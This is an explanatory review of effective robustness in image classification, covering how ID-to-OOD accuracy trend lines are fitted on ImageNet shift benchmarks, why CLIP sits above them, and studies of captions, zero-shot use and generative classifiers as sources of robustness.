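# Effective robustness and how pretraining data shapes out-of-distribution trend lines

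## Trend lines between test sets and the definition of effective robustness

Effective robustness measures how well an image classifier does on images that differ from its training images, after accounting for how well it does on images that resemble them. A classifier assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, and its accuracy is the share of a test set's images that it labels correctly. When researchers test many classifiers on both kinds of images and plot each classifier's two accuracies against each other, the points tend to fall close to a single rising line. This line can be used to predict a classifier's accuracy on the differing images from its accuracy on the similar ones. Its effective robustness is the amount by which its actual accuracy on the differing images exceeds that prediction.

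Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a distribution, which here means all the images that a given collection method would yield. An in-distribution (ID) test set comes from the same source as a model's training data, or researchers treat it as if it does. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set poses the same task with images collected or styled differently. For years, nearly every published classifier stayed near the trend line relating ID accuracy to OOD accuracy. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, scored well above that line, and researchers have since offered competing explanations.

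### The test sets

Most of this work starts from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes with 1.28 million training images. Its held-out validation images usually serve as the ID test set. Several groups have since built OOD test sets that reuse some or all of its classes. The relevant ones here involve natural distribution shifts, which means they consist of unmodified real images. Synthetic shifts are made by altering existing images by computer, for instance by adding noise, blur or artificial fog.

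ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the natural shifts. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to test whether a decade of tuning against the same test images had overfitted models to those images. They returned to the photo site Flickr, took photographs uploaded in roughly the same period as ImageNet's, and paid online workers to select those that showed a given class. They then sampled 10,000 images so that the workers' selection rates matched those for ImageNet's own images in each class. Accuracy was still 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set. Overuse of the old test set seems a poor explanation, because the newest models, which had been exposed to the most tuning, lost slightly less accuracy than the old ones.

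The drop depends heavily on how one selects the images. When Recht and colleagues took the images that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later re-weighting that corrects for statistical bias in the selection and gives a drop of 3.6%. The choice of images matters less for effective robustness, because the measure uses the trend line, wherever it lies, and all three versions of Recht and colleagues' new test set gave a good straight-line fit.

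ObjectNet differs more from ImageNet, with which it shares 113 classes. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes it as a crowd-sourced set with controls over the background, rotation and viewpoint of each object.

ImageNet-R (R for renditions) changes the style of the images. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Hendrycks and colleagues instead collected 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as cartoons, paintings, sculptures, tattoos and origami. ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs in those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch is a similar collection of sketches that covers all of ImageNet's classes.

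ImageNet-A is a different kind of test set because its images were selected using a classifier's results. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded large numbers of photographs for 200 classes. They removed every photograph that a pair of ResNet-50s could classify, and any for which either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They began with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The filter left 8,925, further thinning left 1,452, and they chose 80 of those by hand. The finished set has 7,500 images. The graduate students who built it estimated that they labelled about 90% of the images correctly, while DenseNet-121, a standard network, classified about 2% correctly.

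### From raw accuracy to effective robustness

On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found that a simple equation summarised the models they tested:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The models tested ranged from a method that predated deep learning to the best networks of 2018, and their ranking hardly changed from one test set to the other. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original test set corresponded to a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one.

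A regularity like this makes raw OOD accuracy a bad measure of robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness with a hypothetical pair of models. One falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores a point higher on the shifted set only because its standard accuracy was higher, since it lost 14 points and the first lost 5. The size of the drop is also a poor measure, because if the trend line is steeper than one for one, it predicts smaller drops for models with higher standard accuracy.

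Taori and colleagues therefore compared each model with what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. They fitted the line only to what they called standard models, trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set with no special aim of robustness. They also fitted it on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy x by ln(x/(1−x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so a straight line in raw accuracy must break down somewhere. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, and it gave them the straightest fits. Write β(x) for the OOD accuracy that the line predicts at ID accuracy x, with w as the slope and b as the intercept. Then

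logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

and the effective robustness ρ of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc_id(f)).

The invented values w = 1 and b = −0.55 illustrate the calculation. A model with 76% ID accuracy has a logit of ln(0.76/0.24), or 1.15. Adding b gives 0.60, which corresponds to a predicted OOD accuracy of 64.6%. If the model scores 70% on the OOD test set, its effective robustness is +5.4 points. Because the slope is exactly 1, the shift multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor, here about 0.58. For the hypothetical pair, the same line predicts 69.8% for the model with 80% ID accuracy, which scored 75% and so is 5.2 points above the line. It predicts 83.9% for the model with 90% ID accuracy, which scored 76% and so is 7.9 points below.

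Making a model worse can raise its effective robustness. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this by taking a model that sits on the line and replacing some of its answers with random guesses. On the invented line above, a model with 90% ID accuracy scores 83.9% OOD. If it guesses at random among 1,000 classes half of the time, its accuracy falls to about 45% ID and 42% OOD. The line predicts only 32% OOD for a model with 45% ID accuracy, so the altered model has an effective robustness of almost +10 points.

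For this reason Taori and colleagues paired the measure with a second one, relative robustness. If f′ is the model f after some intervention, such as a new training technique, then

τ(f′) = acc_ood(f′) − acc_ood(f).

A useful intervention should make both ρ and τ positive. In practice as well as in theory, ρ can be positive while τ is negative. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered slightly to fool them, on sets of near-identical video frames. They counted an answer as correct only if the model got every frame in a set right. On one of the two video collections, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, yet the ResNet-50s among them averaged 8.5 points lower on the shifted test than an ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the trend line mainly because their ID accuracy had fallen so far.

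### What the first large comparison found

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, most of them synthetic, and fitted the trend lines to 78 standard models. The r², or share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for, was 1.00 to two decimals on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on the two sets of single video frames. They attributed the looser fit on the video frames to small test sets and to classes that match ImageNet's badly. For each comparison, they restricted ImageNet to the classes that the other test set contains, so that both scores concern the same task.

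Most of the remaining models included some intervention meant to improve robustness, but these interventions rarely raised a model above the trend line on these test sets. Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

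The exceptions at high accuracy were models trained on much more data, and their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, several networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5, and one trained on JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of 300 million images, gained 1.1. Another network trained on JFT-300M stayed on the standard models' trend line, at −0.23 points, despite training on about 300 times as many images as they did.

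That result suggested that quantity alone was not responsible, and Taori and colleagues tested this by training models on less data. They used random subsets of ImageNet with a half, a quarter, and so on down to one thirty-second of the images in each class. They also trained models on 500, 250 and 125 of the classes and evaluated all of these on the same 125. Training on fewer images from the same source lowered both ID and OOD accuracy, but the models stayed on the trend line. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that every subset was smaller than ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't rule out that quantity alone begins to improve effective robustness beyond that size.

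Results on renditions were less consistent. On ImageNet-R, some of the models with extra data were up to 29.1 points above the line, though Taori and colleagues cautioned that the extra data may have contained renditions. Some models without extra data also did well. Hendrycks and colleagues had combined two ways of distorting training images. One of them, DeepAugment, passes the images through a second network whose internals have been randomly disturbed. The combination reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs in the same classes barely changed (7.9% to 8.0%). They took this as clear evidence against the view that robustness techniques cannot help with natural shifts.

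They were right about renditions, since Taori and colleagues measured the same ResNet-50's effective robustness at +10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but on ImageNetV2 it was −0.08. Effective robustness therefore depends on the pair of test sets as well as the model. A technique can help a great deal on one natural shift without contradicting Taori and colleagues' broader claim that only larger and more diverse training data helped across several.

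ImageNet-A breaks the pattern in another way. Its plot bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, about 76% on ImageNet. Weaker models score close to 0.5%, the accuracy of random guessing among 200 classes. Above the bend, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Most of this is because the test set was filtered to exclude every photograph that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Weaker networks mostly fail on the same photographs as ResNet-50, so networks at or below its accuracy score near zero. Stronger networks don't share all of its mistakes, so their accuracy rises quickly. Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy, and they concluded that such filtering can produce test sets that are hard only for the models available at the time.

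### CLIP

Taori and colleagues recorded only modest gains on most test sets, but CLIP made such gains a subject of study. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet, using 500,000 search queries to cover a wide range of topics. They trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusts the networks so that the lists for an image and its own text point in nearly the same direction, while those for mismatched images and texts point apart. In this method, called contrastive training, the model only has to tell which caption goes with which image and never has to produce a caption.

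CLIP can classify images with no further training. Each class name is put into a short phrase such as "a photo of a [class name]", the text network converts the phrases into numbers, and each image is assigned to the phrase whose numbers best match its own. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification because the model has seen none of the benchmark's labelled images. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, and zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on seven natural shifts. The 75% figure depends on using ImageNet as the ID test set for a model that never trained on it, a choice that later researchers disputed.

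### How widely the lines hold

A gain over the line means most where the line itself is dependable. Miller and colleagues set out to learn how common such lines are, with more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. Besides neural networks they included older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. For their axes they used the probit scale, a close relative of the logit that converts each accuracy through the bell curve of the normal distribution. Some of their fits:

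| ID data | OOD data | r² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of its test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet images | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with synthetic fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images, 2002–2013) | Images from 2016–2018, worst region of the world | 0.984 | 162 |
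| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras absent from training | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras absent from training | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, training settings or training time moved it along the line. So did training on random subsets of CIFAR-10 containing 1% to 80% of the images, which agrees with what Taori and colleagues had seen on ImageNet. The wildlife result is weaker than the rest, with an r² of 0.536, and one model's effective robustness measured against such a loose trend would mean little.

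In other cases there was no clear linear trend. In Camelyon17, models predict whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit, with an r² of 0.44, and the trend in the wildlife data broke down when the images were divided differently into training and test sets.

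Pretraining models on other data before training them on the task had mixed effects. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or on the satellite images scored higher on both test sets but stayed on the same trend line as models trained from scratch. On the wildlife images, pretrained models followed a different trend line. Miller and colleagues conjectured that models learn something from ImageNet's varied viewpoints that they can't learn from fixed-camera images, and that this is of little use for satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

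They also built a small mathematical model that shows one way a line could arise. Two classes of data form round, bell-shaped clouds in a space with d dimensions. The shift rescales the distance between the clouds by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ, and it also pushes their centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(acc_ood) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_id),

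where Φ⁻¹ is the probit conversion, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever the classifier relies on, so the push hardly affects it. What remains is the rescaling, which treats all classifiers alike.

The assumptions of this toy model suggest when the linear trend should fail. The first is that the clouds keep their shape. Plain noise changes the shape of real image data, and when Miller and colleagues replaced it with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images (the same pattern of variation across pixels), r² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The second is that the classifier does not depend on the direction of the shift. Pretraining data from another source may carry information about that direction, and a model trained on it can then land above the line. The theorem covers only linear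 classifiers on idealised data, so it cannot show that this happened with CLIP, but it does explain why extra images from the old source might have quite different effects from images from a new source.

### Why similar models fall on one line

Recht and colleagues had offered an even simpler account, in which each image has a difficulty and each model a skill, both single numbers, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties in each test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a model with skill s has an accuracy of Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is then a linear function of skill, so the two accuracies lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. Recht and colleagues did not present this as the true explanation. The main assumption, that a single ranking of images from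 easy to hard holds for every model, is a strong one.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, reached a similar conclusion from two testable assumptions. The first is that better models get right nearly everything that weaker models get right. The second limits the size of the shift by requiring that, for any three models, each pattern of success and failure (say, the best two are right and the third is wrong) be about as common in the new test set as in the old one. The patterns in which all three succeed or all three fail may become more or less common, because this moves all three scores by the same amount.

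Three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% illustrate the argument. If the first condition holds perfectly, the test images form four layers: 60% that all three models label correctly, 10% that only the better two do, 10% that only the best does, and 20% that none does. Each model's accuracy is the sum of the layers it labels correctly. A shift changes the sizes of the layers. As long as the two 10% layers change in similar proportion, the middle model's accuracy stays about halfway between the other two, and the three points stay near a line. Without a limit on the shift, the first three layers could become 50%, 40% and 0%. The accuracies would then be 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model would be 20 points above the line through the other two.

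Limiting the size of the shift is not enough to keep models near the line. Mania and Sra constructed three models with the same starting accuracies that make mistakes independently. A shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 could leave the middle model 16.3 points off the line. If each model instead got right everything that the less accurate ones did, the same shift could leave the middle model at most 5.5 points off.

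Real ImageNet models come close to meeting the first condition. Among the 66 that Mania and Sra examined, the chance that a weaker model was right where a stronger one was wrong was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of them. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the patterns of success and failure became at most 31% rarer or 38% more common, give or take less than one percentage point. These figures guarantee a rough line, but they don't explain why the models lie within about one point of the probit line. Mania and Sra acknowledged that the excellent fit on the probit scale may be partly luck, and a line made of two straight pieces in raw accuracy fitted almost as well.

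In Mania and Sra's analysis, a new model can depart from the trend line in two ways. It may succeed on kinds of images that are much more common in the new test set than in the old, which could happen if it trained on different data. Or it may make different mistakes from earlier models. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP makes different mistakes, but they did not test this. They also could not say whether ordinary classifiers resemble one another so closely because of shared training data, similar designs or something else.

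## The case that CLIP's training method and zero-shot use make it robust

CLIP differed in several ways from the classifiers on the trend line. It learned from captions instead of class labels, used a contrastive objective, and trained on far more images from across the web. Researchers also tested it zero-shot. Any of these differences could have raised it above the line. Radford and colleagues focused mostly on zero-shot use, and later researchers argued that the captions or the objective explained CLIP's robustness.

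### CLIP and a ResNet-101 of equal accuracy

Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot model with ResNet-101. Both models classify 76.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so the trend line predicts the same OOD accuracy for both. Any difference between their scores on a shifted test set is therefore a difference in effective robustness.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
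|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The 74-point difference on ImageNet-A is partly due to how that test set was built. It contains only images that ResNet-50s misclassified, and a ResNet-101 makes many of the same mistakes. This doesn't explain the differences on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet. The smallest difference is on ImageNetV2, the mildest of these shifts.

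Some of CLIP's advantage comes from its ability to classify images using any class names it is given. Two of the seven shifted test sets consist of video frames with broad classes such as "person", which ImageNet lacks. An ordinary ImageNet model is marked correct on "person" if it predicts baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver, whereas CLIP can predict "person" directly. When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP each test set's own class names, its average effective robustness rose by 5 percentage points, mostly because of large gains on a few sets. This is a benefit of zero-shot classification, but it doesn't mean that CLIP has learned better visual features.

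### The argument from not training on the benchmark

A benchmark's training and test images share incidental patterns, such as typical backgrounds or ways of framing an object. A model trained on the benchmark can use these patterns to score well on its test set, but they may be absent from other images. Radford and colleagues argued that a zero-shot model shouldn't be able to exploit patterns found only in the benchmark, because it hasn't trained on that benchmark. In its post announcing CLIP, OpenAI compared ordinary classifiers to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past years' questions.

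Radford and colleagues noted in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still rely on misleading patterns that its pretraining data share with the benchmark. For example, if cows usually stand on grass in both web photographs and ImageNet, CLIP could learn to use grass to recognize cows without training on ImageNet.

Radford and colleagues tested the argument by letting CLIP learn from ImageNet. They left the image network unchanged and fitted a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to its output features using ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equated with about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 and barely changed on the two sets of video frames. It fell on the other four sets, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 points on the sketches,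 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 4.7 points on the renditions. Effective robustness fell by much more than accuracy did, because the trend line predicts a large OOD gain from 9.2 extra points on ImageNet.

Radford and colleagues also fitted classifiers to between 1 and 128 labelled images per class. These few-shot classifiers were still above the trend line of ordinary ImageNet models, but their advantage shrank gradually as the number of images grew, and was mostly gone with the full training set. At 16 images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust.

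The 16-image comparison is the best evidence that zero-shot use contributes to CLIP's robustness, because the two classifiers have the same ImageNet accuracy and use the same image features. They differ only in the weights that turn those features into a choice of class. CLIP's text network computed one set of weights from class names, and the other set was fitted to 16,000 ImageNet photographs. The pretrained features must therefore contain information that supports robust classification, which a classifier fitted to ImageNet does not fully use.

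Radford and colleagues concluded that high effective robustness seems to come from minimising a model's exposure to data from the benchmark's own distribution. But the comparison changes both whether the classifier is zero-shot and which distribution its weights reflect. The text network learned from captions of web images, so the zero-shot weights reflect the web distribution, while the 16-image weights reflect ImageNet's. A researcher who believes robustness depends on the training data's distribution would therefore expect the same result.

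### What Radford and colleagues left open

Radford and colleagues wrote that their results do not necessarily mean that supervised training on ImageNet creates the robustness gap, since CLIP's large and varied dataset or its use of language could also be responsible. They couldn't say whether the 9.2-point gain came from exploiting incidental patterns, or whether training the whole network on ImageNet would have the same effect as fitting a linear classifier. They also acknowledged repeatedly checking CLIP's performance on full validation sets during development, which someone with a truly new task could not do.

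Radford and colleagues' result on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method alone makes a model robust. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, while people reach 99.75% according to OpenAI, and even a linear classifier on the raw pixels beats CLIP. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling MNIST's digits in the pretraining data. They inferred that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and avoids it by training on data so varied that most test images are effectively in-distribution.

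CLIP's developers also checked whether it had trained on copies of the test images. They built a near-duplicate detector and ran it on 35 datasets. Nine had no detected overlap with the pretraining data, and across all 35 the median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%. They compared accuracy on each full test set with accuracy on the images that had no detected copy. The difference exceeded 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and the largest was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. The detector may have missed some copies, and the duplicated images may have been easier or harder than the rest, but differences this small can't account for gains of 35 points or more. However, the search covered only copies of particular images, so it doesn't show how many other sketches and cartoons CLIP had seen.

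### How captions could make a model robust

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, offered a mathematical account of how contrastive training on captions could improve robustness. They distinguish a core feature, which really indicates the class, from a spurious feature, which accompanies the class in the training data but not in general. In their example, nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. Cows vary a lot in appearance and grass varies little, so grass is the easier cue for a classifier trained on labels to learn.

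In the first model, the label y is +1 or −1. The core feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ. The spurious feature is close to +1 or −1 and matches y with probability p, which is nearly 1 in the training data and one half in the test data. Supervised training gives a test accuracy of at most two thirds overall, and at most one third on images where the spurious feature indicates the wrong class.

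Contrastive training must also match each caption to its own image among many images of the same class. To tell one cow photograph from another, the model has to represent the ways in which cows differ. Xue and colleagues call this intra-class contrasting. In their simplified setting, it leads the model to choose a class by the sign of

(1 + σ²) · core feature + (2p − 1) · spurious feature.

With σ = 1 and p close to 1, the core feature gets twice the weight of the spurious one. For an image with y = +1 whose spurious feature is −1, like a cow on a beach, the model is right if twice the core feature exceeds 1, which happens 69% of the time. This rises to about 93% when the spurious feature agrees with the label. The average of the two cases is 81%, close to the 85% that Xue and colleagues give as the ceiling for any model.

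The second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, uses details from other classes. Photographs labelled "tree" may all show green leaves, while a photograph labelled "wolf" has a bare tree in the background. A caption that mentions the tree teaches the model that trees need not be green, but the label "wolf" can't teach this. Here the model has 2m classes, α is the strength of the spurious feature, and β measures how strongly the features of one class appear in images of others. For α = 10 and β = 1/3, supervised training reaches at most 60% on the test distribution. Contrastive training reaches 100% provided that

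β²m > α²(1 + β)/(1 − β) − 1 + β².

With the same α and β, m must exceed 1,792, which means more than about 3,580 classes. That is several times the number in ImageNet, so the guarantee requires both the right training method and captions that cover a very wide range of subjects.

Xue and colleagues claim gains in effective robustness as well as in raw OOD accuracy. In their first model, supervised training gives slightly better ID accuracy than contrastive training, and in the second both reach 100%, so better ID accuracy can't explain contrastive training's OOD advantage. Their account also agrees with Radford and colleagues' adaptation experiment, because fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features is supervised training, which by Xue and colleagues' analysis should bring back the preference for spurious features.

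In the theory, CLIP's robustness advantage depends on what captions mention, and it disappears if they contain only the class name. Describing the core feature in detail (what this particular cow looks like) helps, but detail about the spurious feature makes almost no difference. The proofs also assume linear networks and a simplified version of CLIP's objective.

The experiments on real images are less convincing than the proofs. For the main comparison, Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of frozen pretrained encoders, using two captioned datasets and six shifted versions of ImageNet. The caption-trained models were more robust for their ID accuracy, but their ID accuracy was lower, and both methods had about the same OOD accuracy. The caption-trained models therefore had effective robustness but little or no relative robustness. Xue and colleagues expect the advantage to grow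 with larger datasets, but they lacked the computing resources to test this. Replacing captions with bare labels reduced robustness. In models trained from scratch, removing the contrast between images of the same class also reduced it.

### Captions and transfer accuracy

Several groups have compared training with and without captions on the same images, but many measured transfer accuracy, which differs from effective robustness. Researchers measure transfer by applying a pretrained model to a new task, such as identifying types of aircraft, usually after fitting a linear probe to that task's labelled images. Effective robustness concerns new images for the same task, so a training method could improve one without changing the other.

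Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP's method with SimCLR, which is also contrastive but uses only images. SimCLR learns to match two altered versions of the same image, such as two crops with different colours, whereas CLIP learns to match an image to its caption. Santurkar and colleagues used the same image network, alterations and training images for both, and measured average transfer accuracy over 12 tasks.

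Santurkar and colleagues began with COCO, a set of about 120,000 images for which paid workers wrote five descriptive captions each. SimCLR averaged 56.0% and CLIP 57.5%. Drawing one of the five captions at random each time an image came up, instead of always using the same one, raised CLIP to 61.3%. Captions scraped from the web were less useful. With 100,000 images from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs captioned with the titles users gave them, CLIP averaged 34.7% and SimCLR 55.5%. When they replaced the titles with captions from an image-captioning model, CLIP rose to 54.8%, and with five generated captions per image it reached 58.8%.

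With enough data, even the original titles helped. CLIP overtook SimCLR at about 50,000 images on COCO and 500,000 on YFCC. Beyond a certain point, SimCLR gained little from more images. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that a caption can help more than any number of extra images.

That conclusion has not held for newer image-only methods. Fan, Tong and colleagues trained CLIP and the image-only method DINOv2 on the same 2 billion web images, using models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, 2025). They connected each model to a language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions about images. CLIP's average score mostly stopped improving at 3 billion parameters, but DINOv2's kept rising and passed CLIP's at 5 billion. DINOv2 also did better with a linear probe on ImageNet. Captions may still have helped select the images, since the builders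 of the dataset, MetaCLIP, chose images by matching their captions against a long list of terms.

The two studies show that captions can make a model's features more useful for new tasks, depending on the captions, the image-only method used for comparison and the scale of training. Neither study compares models against a trend line, so they don't show that captions raise effective robustness.

### Captions and robustness on the same images

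Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, came closer to testing robustness. They trained CLIP and DINO, an earlier image-only method, on the same 10 million web images with the same network design. With linear probes, the two models had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO) and on ImageNetV2 (53.0% and 53.5%). Captions made a large difference only in telling similar classes apart. CLIP scored 74.7% on car models, compared with 54.1% for DINO, and led by 9.3 points on bird species.

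Liu and colleagues concluded that the scale of the training data governs robustness, but their experiment held that scale fixed. The experiment does show that captions gave no visible advantage on ImageNetV2, though this is a mild shift on which even the original CLIP gained only 5.8 points. Comparing linear probes can also reveal little about zero-shot robustness, because a probe trains on ImageNet's labels, and training on those labels removed most of CLIP's effective robustness in Radford and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues' figures for the publicly released models show the same thing. With probes, OpenAI's CLIP and the original DINO each scored 10.6 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although CLIP had trained on 400 million images and DINO on 1.28 million.

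Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, avoided this problem by training ordinary classifiers on captioned web images. They searched each caption for ImageNet class names, used any match as the image's label and discarded images without a match. A standard classifier could then learn from the same web images as a CLIP-style model, without later training on ImageNet.

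On LAION and CC12M, two collections of web images with accompanying text, the standard classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP-style models, but on YFCC they were always less robust. Whether CLIP's objective produces a more robust model than ordinary classification therefore depends on the source of the images and captions, which is hard to explain if the objective is what makes a model robust.

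Feuer and colleagues also built CaptionNet, a group of datasets with 100 ImageNet classes, so that both kinds of model could reach high accuracy. When trained on a mixture of 713,000 images, most with labels matched from LAION captions, the standard classifier averaged 54.6% on four shifted test sets and the CLIP-style model 29.6%. When trained on 4.1 million images, mostly from YFCC, the CLIP-style model averaged 32.7% and the standard classifier 17.9%. These results show which method used a given dataset better, but not which had more effective robustness, because they compare raw OOD accuracy and the two models' ID accuracy differed by at least 11 points on every dataset from which both could learn.

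In their view, captions help mainly indirectly, as a way to choose images and as a source of labels. One of their experiments separates the effect of choosing images by caption from that of the objective by training two CLIP-style models on YFCC images. The first used 2 million random images and reached 11.9% on ImageNet and an average of 5.4% on the shifted sets. The second used 2.2 million images whose captions contained a class name and reached 16.7% and 10.8%. Filtering by caption doubled average OOD accuracy with the same objective and nearly the same number of images.

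Training can also use language without a caption for each image. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, trained classifiers on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and added a term to the training objective that encourages the network to treat two images as similar when a language model treats the descriptions of their classes as similar. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 10.6% to 15.0%, a gain in relative robustness, but ID accuracy also rose, from 58.7% to 65.6%. On the logit scale, a trend line with a slope of about 1.3 would account for the whole gain on ImageNet-R. Without a line fitted to other TinyImageNet models, one can't tell whether effective robustness improved.

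### Generative classifiers and other objectives

The clearest sign that a training objective can affect robustness comes from generative classifiers, which are trained quite differently from CLIP. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier instead learns the probability of the image given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. To classify an image, the classifier adds noise to it, removes the noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error.

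A discriminative classifier can stop learning once a shortcut, such as a typical background, gives the right answer on most training images. A generative classifier has to account for everything in the image, so it must learn the core features too. Li and colleagues found support for this by comparing training updates on examples where the shortcut works. The updates to a discriminative model soon shrank almost to nothing, while those to a generative model did not.

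They trained every model from scratch on the same data for five tasks. For most tasks, they measured OOD performance by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup the model handles worst. An example of such a subgroup is blond men in a set of portraits where nearly all blond people are women.

| Task | Standard classifier: ID / shifted (%) | Generative classifier: ID / shifted (%) | Generative models relative to the discriminative trend |
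|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on mismatched backgrounds) | 88.8 / 32.2 | 96.8 / 79.4 | On the same line |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 / 27.5 | 62.8 / 35.8 | On the same line |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 / 50.5 | 91.2 / 69.4 | Above |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 / 53.3 | 79.8 / 61.4 | Above |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 | Possibly above, but the data are noisy |

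On Waterbirds, the generative models have the largest gain in the table, 47 points, but they also have higher ID accuracy and stay on the discriminative models' trend line, so the gain is not effective robustness. On CelebA and CivilComments, they are above the trend line. Li and colleagues describe their approach as the first algorithmic one to achieve effective robustness. This overlooks the DeepAugment combination from Hendrycks and colleagues, which was already well above the line on ImageNet-R without extra data.

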